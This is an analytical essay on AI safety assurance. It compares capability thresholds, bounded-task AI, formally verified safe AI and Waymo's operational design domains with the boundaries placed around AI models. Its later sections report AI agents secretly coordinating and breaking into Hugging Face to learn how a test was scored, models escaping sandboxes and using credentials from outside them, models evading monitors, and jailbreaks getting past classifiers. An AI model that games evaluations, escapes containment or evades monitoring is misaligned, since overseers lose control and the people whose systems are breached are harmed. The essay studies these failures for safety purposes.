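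According to AISI, every method for making very capable models safe depends on unsolved scientific problems, so anyone writing a safety case has to assume the results of future experiments. They also need evidence from failed attacks, which is hard to interpret. If a red team finds nothing, someone has to show whether the system was safe or the team lacked skill or motivation. Researchers also disagree widely about whether capable models will try to subvert safety measures, whether people can supervise systems more able than themselves, and whether mathematical proofs of safety are practical. AISI listed "Observational Design Domains", presumably a slip for operational design domains, among the possible tools, but was unsure how much structure of this sort would suit frontier AI.

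### Capability thresholds

Companies build their safety policies around capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that at least 12 companies have frontier AI safety policies and that most of the policies contain thresholds. Google derives its "critical capability levels" by tracing the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and identifying the smallest set of abilities that a model would need to complete such a path.

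OpenAI published its current tiers in May 2026, in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to explain how it complies with new laws. It counts as severe, for example, a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Shortened, some of the companies' thresholds read:

| Company | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Tier 2: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats. Tier 3: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes a threat without human intervention. | Tier 3: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems by itself, or plans and executes novel attacks from a general goal. |
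| Anthropic | Known weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training. Novel weapons: replaces scarce experts for a well-funded team. | No threshold in its main table. |
| Google | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. |

Anthropic's decision to leave cyberattacks out of its core threats is controversial. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks the company needs to deal with them anyway. The companies also set thresholds for danger from the models themselves. For instance, OpenAI's second tier for loss of control describes a model that can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests.

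Developers cannot test directly whether a model would help someone make a weapon, so they use proxies, as in the cyber template. OpenAI says a low score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. The company has still treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. It also regards the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may find better ways to draw them out. Google sets alert levels below its critical levels so that it has time to respond before a model reaches a critical level.

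Crossing a threshold has different consequences at each company. Under its older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At "Critical", the level of Astra's cyber abilities, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Anthropic used to promise to pause if it could not put the necessary protections in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to meet the recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That may be right, but a threshold is a weaker safeguard if crossing it no longer commits anyone to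 stop.

### Is a threshold a hazard?

An engineer who shares Khlaaf's approach would say that the companies' starting point is wrong. A hazard has a severity and a frequency, and "helps a novice create a known threat" describes at most one of them. The engineer would also want to know how many people will try, through which product, and what obstacles they will face. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* treats frontier AI as safety-critical only in some deployment contexts. It also calls for a safety case that follows a system from the start of development until it goes out of service, and a test score from the week before release would cover only a small part of that period.

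Defenders of thresholds can reply that an inability argument doesn't depend on how often people try to misuse the model. Suppose that 20 people a year seriously try to use a model for a biological attack. Filters stop 19 of them, and the model's help adds one percentage point to the remaining person's chance of success. That makes about one additional attack a century. If someone steals and publishes the weights, the filters no longer protect against misuse, and with all 20 getting help, there is about one additional attack every five years. But if the model gives no useful help, there are no additional attacks, however many people try and whoever holds the weights, so a developer that can prove this doesn't need to know how the model will be used.

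Once the model does help, the engineer's questions apply again, because the answer depends on the number of attempts and the strength of the filters. Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case sets a limit of one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Even one additional attack on that scale per century would be about 100,000 times the limit. All the inputs here are invented, and real ones would be little better than guesses. Goemans and colleagues refuse to put a number on acceptable cyber risk because it would suggest a precision that nobody has.

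The companies consider likelihood at this later stage. OpenAI estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Google looks at how likely misuse is, how often people have attempted it, how well the safeguards hold up and how many people will have access. A small private release may therefore be acceptable where a public one is not. This comes close to judging a use, but the companies are judging a way of giving people access rather than a task. Buhl and colleagues regard capability thresholds as a stopgap and want developers to move towards measuring risk directly.

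A more doubtful consideration of Google's is that a release is less likely to add risk if another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. This is true of each release taken separately, but if every company reasons this way, the weakest safeguards on the market become the standard for all. Anthropic also compares itself with competitors, but commits to reporting the absolute risk of its models as well.

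Thresholds also leave out most ordinary harm. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that inability arguments do not yet work well for malfunctions or the diffuse effects of widespread use. For example, a model that stays below every threshold in the table could still offer a man with chest pain an appointment in three weeks, when he may need emergency care.

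## The view that AI should be kept to bounded tasks

Some researchers would rather avoid assessing open-ended models. They argue that if nobody can list the tasks a system will face, engineers should instead build systems limited to a known set of tasks.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made a book-length case for keeping AI to bounded tasks in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Companies were building services such as translation, speech recognition and route planning, each for one kind of task. Drexler thought the industry was heading toward more of these services, rather than toward what people worried about advanced AI mostly imagined, a single agent that would plan and act in pursuit of a goal and come to outperform humans at everything. He argued that the services together could eventually do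 whatever such an agent could, because one of them would develop new services. He called this comprehensive AI services.

Drexler calls a task bounded when its objective has limits in space, time and scope. He would also have developers penalise the use of computing resources and side effects when they optimise a system. His main example is translation, where the system takes in text, produces text in another language, and is then done. A translator may need to know a lot about chemistry or football to choose the right words, but nothing that happens after the translation is finished matters to the task.

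Drexler's argument is partly a response to instrumental convergence, the idea that a wide range of final goals would give an AI system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. On this view, even a system that only had to play the best possible chess might turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler replies that this applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. If a translation system seized a data centre, it would only delay the sentence it was translating. He also expected bounded systems to lack skills they didn't need, because those skills would use computing power and developers would optimise them away. For example, he wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path.

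### A bounded task and a bounded domain

An ODD limits the conditions in which a system works, whereas Drexler's bounds limit what the system is meant to achieve and for how long. A system can have either kind of limit without the other:

| | Stated conditions | Any conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded task | The campus shuttle takes a student from the library to the sports hall. | A translator turns any text, from anyone, into French. |
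| Open-ended goal | An AI manager keeps raising the shuttle's fare income. | An agent with internet access keeps increasing the money in an account. |

An AI manager could keep a shuttle within its operational design domain (ODD) and still find that income rises when bicycle racks are harder to reach. Drexler's example of a dangerous system is an agent with a financial account, which might bet on falling share prices and then crash a power grid.

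An AI translator is safe in the sense that it has no reason to do anything except translate, but it will also translate instructions for making a poison. Bounding the task therefore protects mainly against a system acting on its own initiative, and much less against misuse. Drexler accepts that AI services could make malicious people more powerful.

### When services combine

A company can start a new bounded task as soon as one ends, so it can in effect build the AI manager from bounded tasks. Suppose the shuttle company links four services. One forecasts demand, one sets fares, one writes advertisements, and one builds new services whenever income stalls. Every night, a short script runs all four, each of which finishes by morning, and gives more money to whichever raised income most.

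Drexler warns that linked services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and says no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. But he thinks developers can learn which combinations to avoid, and that this is easier than controlling a single agent that modifies itself. To make collusion harder, they can use different systems to propose and criticise answers, give each system only the information it needs, and keep no memory between tasks. They can also monitor which services a system uses. A system that organises food production has good reason to use a delivery service, but a request from it for help with synthesising neurotoxins should trigger a warning.

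These precautions seem useful against components that deceive their owner, but they do less about the shuttle company's script, which does exactly what its owner wants. Someone who wants money rather than a particular service has a strong incentive to build such a loop, and Drexler concedes that money-maximising agents are an especially difficult case.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

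Drexler gives reasons to expect good behaviour from bounded systems, but no guarantee. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers should provide one, because testing can miss serious failures. For example, testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, and produces a certificate that others can check.

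Suppose an AI system controls the pump for a 100-cubic-metre campus water tank. Every hour it decides whether to run the pump, and it tries to do so when electricity is cheap.

- World model: the pump adds 12 cubic metres an hour when it is on. The campus uses between 2 and 9 cubic metres an hour, and the model makes no assumption about which amounts are more likely.
- Specification: at the end of every hour, the tank holds at least 20 cubic metres, as a reserve for firefighters, and at most 95.
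- Verifier: with the pump on, the tank gains between 3 and 10 cubic metres, so "on" is safe if it holds no more than 85. With the pump off, it loses between 2 and 9, so "off" is safe if it holds at least 29.

Every level from 20 to 95 meets at least one of these two conditions, so there is always a safe choice, and a safe choice always keeps the level in that range. If the tank starts in that range and the verifier blocks unsafe choices, the specification holds indefinitely. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI chooses, so the AI can be a neural network that nobody understands.

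But the proof holds only as long as the world model is right. If a pipe bursts and 40 cubic metres drain away in an hour, the firefighters may lose their reserve. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, the specification holds for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 100,000 and each step is an hour, this lower bound is 99.98% for a day but only about 92% for a year.

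The university would therefore want an alarm that goes off when the tank empties faster than the model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues propose similar monitoring for self-driving cars. Software would check whether the world model's assumptions about the ODD still hold, and if they don't, a backup system with a smaller set of safety rules would take over. In the water tank example, "between 2 and 9 cubic metres an hour" is in effect part of the ODD.

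### Harm that is hard to define

"Never give harmful advice" is harder to specify than a water level. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a chatbot's advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world. Developers could instead require that the model never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could measure something simpler, such as complaints, but a capable system might learn to reduce complaints without reducing harm. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

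People's behaviour is also hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of things a person might do and requiring the system to be safe for all of them, much as the pump's verifier allows for any water use from 2 to 9 cubic metres. That range is narrow, whereas someone who reads a chatbot's answer could do almost anything next. If the world model allows for that, hardly any answer is provably safe. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn part of the world model themselves, in a form that people can check mathematically, but this is still mostly a research plan.

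Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, and that all of them rest on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. The second point is fair, but the first is weaker because a red team can often recognise a harmful answer without a definition of harm. They also argue that if AI systems can plan well enough to endanger humanity, it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker can find one plan that works without a model accurate enough for a verifier to cover every way things could go wrong.

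A more practical reply is to specify physical outcomes instead of the model's words. Engineers can't write down what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every image, but they can require that the car not hit anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A chatbot might still explain how to make a virus, but its user couldn't produce the DNA on such a machine. This seems much more feasible than proving that every answer is harmless, though it helps only if malicious users can't get an older machine.

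### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government. The programme began in mid-2024 with three parts. Researchers would build tools for writing world models and checking proofs, train specialised AI to use the tools, and apply the results in areas such as energy and supply chains. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", which verify what it does.

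The early applications were narrow. According to the University of Oxford (2025), one project aimed to provide guarantees for AI that analyses business processes. In another, a start-up called HASH interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the work on specialised AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he had come to expect general frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. Funding applications were about to close, and he thought he would probably reject them all. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

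ARIA later also dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and concentrates on making society more resilient. The programme now has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. It is building tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

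This has a good precedent in an American military research programme, where formally verified software withstood sustained red-team attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. But the effort of writing proofs grew steeply with the size of the software, and Ammann hopes AI will change that. Some work on the original problem continues, including an Oxford project on certifying AI agents that ARIA's *Funded projects* lists as active. ARIA's programme now mostly aims, though, to guarantee the software that AI writes, which is easier to specify than the behaviour of the AI itself.

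### Can narrow systems compete?

Drexler expected developers to remove skills that a task didn't need, but his report contains an early sign that they might not. He notes that Google had trained one model to translate between 12 pairs of languages, and that it did nearly as well as the best single-pair models without being any larger. Later multilingual models did better still. Developers have since trained single models to do many more kinds of task, and a hospital that wants a booking assistant has little reason to train one from scratch when it can adapt a general model with a page of instructions.

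ARIA's change of plan is strong evidence that specialised models are losing ground, because an organisation committed to bounded AI had the money to train them and chose not to. Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five frontier models had exceeded his expectations. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself. The testers estimated this would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

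This evidence comes from programming and mathematics, where general models are especially strong. A pump controller does one fixed task, and a small program written for that task needs little computing power and is much easier to verify than a general model. Specialised medical models, such as the one that recommended drug doses for sepsis, may have the same advantages.

Supporters of bounded AI can also accept broadly trained models as long as their use is narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues place no limits on how developers produce the AI behind the verifier. A general-purpose model could control the water pump if it can only switch the pump on or off and the verifier checks each choice. Companies can similarly use filters and access limits to narrow what a general model does for its users. But these restrictions don't help if someone steals the model.

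### A legal limit on general AI

A company that builds only bounded systems may lose customers to competitors that don't. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised March 2025) that governments should set a limit for everyone. On the essay's website, he calls for closing the "gates" to smarter-than-human, autonomous, general-purpose AI, and compares this to existing limits on nuclear technology and human eugenics.

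Aguirre would keep AI's general capability at roughly the human level. In the conclusion of Keep the Future Human, he argues that this would leave room for an enormous industry in medicine, research and consumer products. Humanity could still decide to go further later, given strong safety guarantees and a global dialogue.

Aguirre sets a different limit from Drexler, who would accept a superintelligent translator because its task is bounded. Under Aguirre's proposal, a chatbot with roughly human abilities could be legal even though nobody can list its tasks. The hospital could keep using its booking assistant, but somebody would still have to show that it recognises a heart attack.

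The proposal also depends on governments cooperating, though Aguirre thinks they would need to do so less than people might expect. Ammann's assessment gives some reason for doubt. ARIA wanted agreement only on how to deploy powerful AI, not on whether to build it, and she thinks even that agreement has become less likely to come in time.

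## Can the permitted domain be stated and enforced?

An operational design domain (ODD) protects people only if someone can write the limits down and keep the system inside them. Supporters of bounded AI and engineers who judge safety for a stated use rely on both steps. Researchers who want to test the model itself doubt the second step, because attackers and thieves ignore limits. Waymo's robotaxis are a good test of both steps, because the company has filed its limits with California's regulators and in 2026 had to pull its cars out of parts of the permitted domain several times.

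### A domain with few exclusions

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which sets the conditions for charging passengers in driverless cars, approved Waymo's latest filing with effect from August 14, 2026. Shortened, the ODD that Waymo attached reads:

| Heading | Waymo's domain in California |
| --- | --- |
| Roads | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads and other roads; parking lots and driveways |
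| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain, fog and other conditions, but no driverless operation in widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Time | All hours of the day and night |
| Place | The area marked on a map |
| Adjustable limits | Waymo may restrict some or all of its cars at certain times, around certain road features or in certain weather |

Apart from its geographic limits, Waymo's domain excludes only snow and ice, and neither is common in San Francisco or Los Angeles. The maker of the campus shuttle excluded low sun, fog and fast traffic, so it never had to show that the shuttle could handle them. Waymo includes nearly all the difficult conditions, so its cars may meet dense fog on a freeway at night, a burst water main, a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a lane closed off with cones. A passenger can therefore learn little from the ODD about whether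 a ride is safe, because safety depends almost entirely on how well the software drives.

The one weather exclusion, for "widespread" snow, is also vague. The filing gives no depth or percentage for "widespread", though Waymo may well use one internally. There is no cut-off for fog, but the cars tend to drive more slowly as it thickens.

The last row matters most in practice. It allows Waymo to run its cars within tighter limits than the regulator approved and to change those tighter limits at any time. Waymo says that a car that encounters conditions outside its current limits can bring itself to a minimal risk condition.

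### Floods and closed lanes

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but drove on instead of stopping, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

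Waymo narrowed its limits the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report in May. The temporary fix didn't require the cars to get better at judging flood water, since staff can check a forecast and a map before a car sets out. Waymo presumably lost some trips on roads that stayed dry.

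The trouble on freeways took longer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's own chronology:

- April 11 and 19: in six separate events in Phoenix, cars drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones that road crews had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation dealt with closures.
- May 18: seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.
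- June 8: Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles.
- June 16 to 29: Waymo installed new software on every vehicle capable of driverless operation. The cars would now recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help.
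- June 25: Waymo began to resume freeway driving.

Passengers in the Bay Area waited longer for freeway rides. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported on July 30 that the rides would resume there in the coming days, so the June date probably marks the start of a gradual return.

The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo's recall documents list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Nobody was hurt. Three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the Burlingame incident to November 5, but it is probably the one the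 recall documents place on November 9.

On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The DMV called the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into active construction zones, in a statement printed in *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then withdrew from freeways in its other markets. Its new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and for now the remedy is to keep them off freeways.

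DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman linked these events to the incidents of May 18. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes him as saying that they came after the "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed those incidents. Waymo had finished installing the June software by June 29, so the cars that entered closed lanes in October and November almost certainly had that version or a later one. The June remedy was therefore not enough. It may still have helped, but finding out would require comparing incidents per freeway mile before and after the change. The underlying flaw may also be new. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo describes the November defect as a car entering a closed lane and continuing to drive in it "in unusual circumstances". The new recall also includes Waymo's newer sixth-generation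 system.

### Limits on a map and limits the car must see

Because Waymo's domain is divided by type of road, the company could suspend freeway rides and keep its cars on surface streets, where they make more than half a million trips a week. It had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Without such a division, the DMV would have had to choose between grounding the whole fleet and tolerating the hazard. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, which lets it collect the evidence it needs to resume freeway rides.

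A freeway ban is easy to enforce because freeways are on the map, so the route planner can leave them out and the car never has to recognise one. A ban on closed lanes would depend on the car recognising the closure. If it doesn't recognise that the cones mark a closure, it also can't detect that it has left its domain. Excluding construction zones from the ODD would then make the document look more careful without keeping the car away from road crews.

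The DMV seems to have understood this. Before Waymo can return, it must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations *within* their ODD. With better information about planned works, Waymo can map some closures in advance, but a crash or a police roadblock closes a lane without notice.

School buses are a similar problem, but harder to avoid. Drivers in the United States must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, and Waymo updated its software in late 2025 because its cars had passed stopped buses. Most of the reported violations came after the company said it had installed the update, and in November NHTSA began to investigate whether the fix had failed, according to Claims Journal. Waymo can't remove school buses from its maps, and keeping its cars off residential streets at the start and end of the school day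 would eliminate far more trips than leaving out a few flooded roads.

California's new rules let local emergency officials declare temporary zones that driverless cars may not enter and that any car already inside must leave, according to Sierra Daily News. The officials notify the manufacturer, so a car can avoid a gas leak without having to detect it.

### Monitoring the limits while driving

Some conditions change too quickly for a map, so engineers handle them with runtime monitoring. Software compares sensor readings with the limits of the ODD throughout the drive and can slow or stop the vehicle when readings fall outside them.

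Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, design such a monitor for a self-parking car. They start with a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and trace its causes to conditions that sensors can measure, each with a unit and a scale. For example, heavy rain starts at 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the worst class of fog means visibility below 60 metres. During the drive, a Bayesian network (a model of how probabilities depend on one another) combines the sensor readings with what engineers know about the object detector and its training data. The monitor then estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

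Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also adjust the limits automatically, using simulated drives in which the car succeeded or failed. Some of the resulting rules look odd. In otherwise identical conditions, one rule puts every speed above about 44 km/h outside the ODD, while another puts speeds above about 57 km/h back inside if it isn't raining too hard. Before trusting the limits, an engineer would want to know whether this pattern comes from the car's behavior or from chance in the simulated drives.

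*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, from the German Aerospace Center, learns the whole domain from recorded conditions. Suppose the shuttle's engineers describe each successful trip by its rainfall and brightness and plot the trips as points. Each point *i* gives any new set of conditions *x* a score of

αᵢ(*x*) = exp(−*d*²/2),

where *d* is the distance between them after rescaling. The score is 1 at the point itself, about 0.61 at a distance of one and about 0.14 at a distance of two. The scores combine into

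α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*))(1 − α₂(*x*)) … (1 − α_N(*x*)),

and *x* belongs to the ODD if α(*x*) reaches a threshold. If this morning's weather is at a distance of one from two recorded trips, and far from all others, the result is 1 − 0.39 × 0.39, or about 0.85. For an evening at a distance of two from both, it is about 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, the shuttle would run in the morning and stay parked in the evening.

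Engineers set the threshold using other recorded conditions known to be acceptable, so that the monitor wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of them. They can also supply conditions known to be unacceptable, and the method shrinks the areas around nearby points until none of these conditions falls inside them. The method gives the same result whatever the order of the data, which makes it easier for a certifier to check.

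However, both methods need conditions that engineers can express as a few measurements, such as rainfall. A construction zone is harder to measure because its arrangement of cones, signs, trucks and people looks different every time. A car needs a trained neural network to recognise one. The German researchers leave neural networks out of their monitor. They argue that a network that checked whether conditions were inside the ODD would need its own assurance and, in a safety-critical system, another ODD.

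### Boundaries for AI models

Nearly every boundary developers put around a general-purpose model depends on a similar judgement by a neural network or on people's good behaviour.

**Usage policies** are the closest equivalent to a filed ODD. Developers publish lists of uses they forbid, such as weapons development and fraud, and customers agree to them. The lists are easy to write, but they don't prevent anything until someone detects a violation. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. The company noticed, investigated and closed the accounts, but a few of the intrusions had already succeeded. A policy backed by monitoring can therefore limit how long misuse lasts, but it doesn't stop misuse from starting.

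**Topic restrictions** are instructions to the model. The hospital from the earlier example might tell its booking assistant to discuss only appointments. The model has to both interpret and obey this instruction, and the jailbreak rates that McDermid and colleagues cite suggest that such instructions can work poorly against someone trying to get round them. The hospital could enforce the restriction much better by replacing free text with buttons for the clinic, date and time. Nobody could then ask the assistant about poisons, but the man with chest pain couldn't mention his symptoms either, so the assistant couldn't send him to a nurse.

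**Classifiers** are separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs. Sharma and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, tested them on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests and raised computing costs by about 24%. In a public challenge in February 2025, four people still got through all eight levels.

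These results are from early 2025, and newer classifiers may well do better. But even a better classifier works only when it is running, as the gap in coverage on Anthropic's human feedback platforms showed.

**Vetted access** restricts who may use a model, for example by giving the strongest cybersecurity abilities only to companies that defend networks. It resembles Waymo's map because someone checks the user's identity before the model receives anything, so a cleverly worded prompt can't change the result. The restriction still depends on the quality of the vetting and the customer's own security, and it no longer applies if someone steals the weights. Developers seem to have published little about how often vetted users break the rules, so it is hard to measure how well this works.

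**Isolated test environments**, or sandboxes, are computers where a developer can test a model's dangerous abilities without giving it access to real systems. In principle, this is the strongest of the five boundaries. Whatever a model writes, it can't reach other systems without a network connection, much as an airport shuttle on an enclosed track can't turn onto a highway.

### When the declared boundary is not the real one

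In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of many AI agents that it believed it had isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

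Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the environment to the internet. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

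In both the OpenAI and the Anthropic cases, people relied on a boundary that existed in the test's description but not on the network. The nearest equivalent for the shuttle would be a map that shows a locked gate where the road is open. A careful student driver would notice the traffic lights and buses beyond the gate and turn back. Anthropic thinks its models should have done something similar. The models came across evidence that the systems were real, but discounted it and carried on with the task. The company judged this to be misaligned behaviour, though it found no attempt to hide anything. Waymo's car likewise detected the flood water and drove on. For both kinds of system, detecting a problem helps only if the system is designed to stop in response.

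Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) describes tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and a few months later Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. But the newer model also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, so it may behave differently outside tests.

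The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that recent models told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes were more likely than older ones to evade a monitor that saw only their actions. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) found that when METR's testing began, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since started to monitor these runs for its most capable models.

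OpenAI also changed the boundary itself. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. This is more like barring a self-driving car from freeways than teaching it to handle traffic cones. But a model that can't reach the internet during training can't practise some of the work that customers will want from it.

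### Weather, meaning and attackers

Engineers can measure a rain sensor's error by comparing it with a better instrument. But whether a message falls inside a chatbot's domain depends on its meaning and often on facts that are not in the message, as with Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email. A developer can use Khlaaf's taxonomy to name the permitted users and field of use, but someone still has to decide whether each request fits them.

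Carmakers face a smaller version of this difficulty when a car must identify a construction zone or interpret an officer's directions. Waymo's other November recall came after a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. So a car's ODD also contains some conditions defined by numbers and others that depend on meaning. Waymo can state and enforce limits on roads, hours and weather reasonably well, and has had most trouble with conditions that its cars must interpret.

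A bigger difference is that attackers keep changing their requests to get past a classifier. Snow doesn't adapt in this way, so a detector that worked last winter will probably work this winter. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of getting past a classifier, someone who made 50 attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer that watches for repeated attempts can close the account long before the fiftieth. But a successful attacker can also share the method, which gives everyone else a much higher chance of success, whereas one car's failure to recognise a patch of ice doesn't make other cars more likely to fail.

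The fallback also differs. A car at the edge of its domain can usually stop. Stopping on a freeway may be dangerous, and Waymo's June software responded to a possible construction zone by slowing down and relying more on remote staff. Still, engineers can work out a reasonable fallback in advance for most roads.

A chatbot's obvious fallback is to refuse. Refusing does little harm when someone wants a rude limerick, but a child who has swallowed bleach may die if the chatbot won't tell a parent what to do. Suppose a developer receives ten million requests, 100 of which are serious attempts to get help with a weapon, and uses classifiers with the 2025 error rates. The classifiers would stop about 96 of the attempts but also refuse about 38,000 harmless requests, or roughly 400 for each attempt stopped. That may be justified for biological weapons, where one success could kill thousands, but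 it would be hard to justify for topics on which people urgently need advice. For those topics, a better fallback is to hand over to a person or give the number of a poison centre. However, each topic needs its own fallback, whereas a self-driving car can make much the same stop for fog, a flat tyre or a broken sensor.

AI agents, which act on computers instead of only answering, are more like cars because someone can halt them. OpenAI can now stop the model output of an internal job within 35 seconds of an order. Whether stopping leads to a safe state depends on what the agent was doing. For example, the worst time to stop an agent may be when it is halfway through moving patient records from one database to another.

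### What would settle the question

For cars, the next evidence will come when Waymo asks to return to California's freeways. If its cars then drive there for a year without entering closed lanes, and Waymo publishes the number of freeway miles, that will be good evidence that software can learn to recognise this part of the domain. A third failed fix would suggest that carmakers should exclude any condition they can't map or measure.

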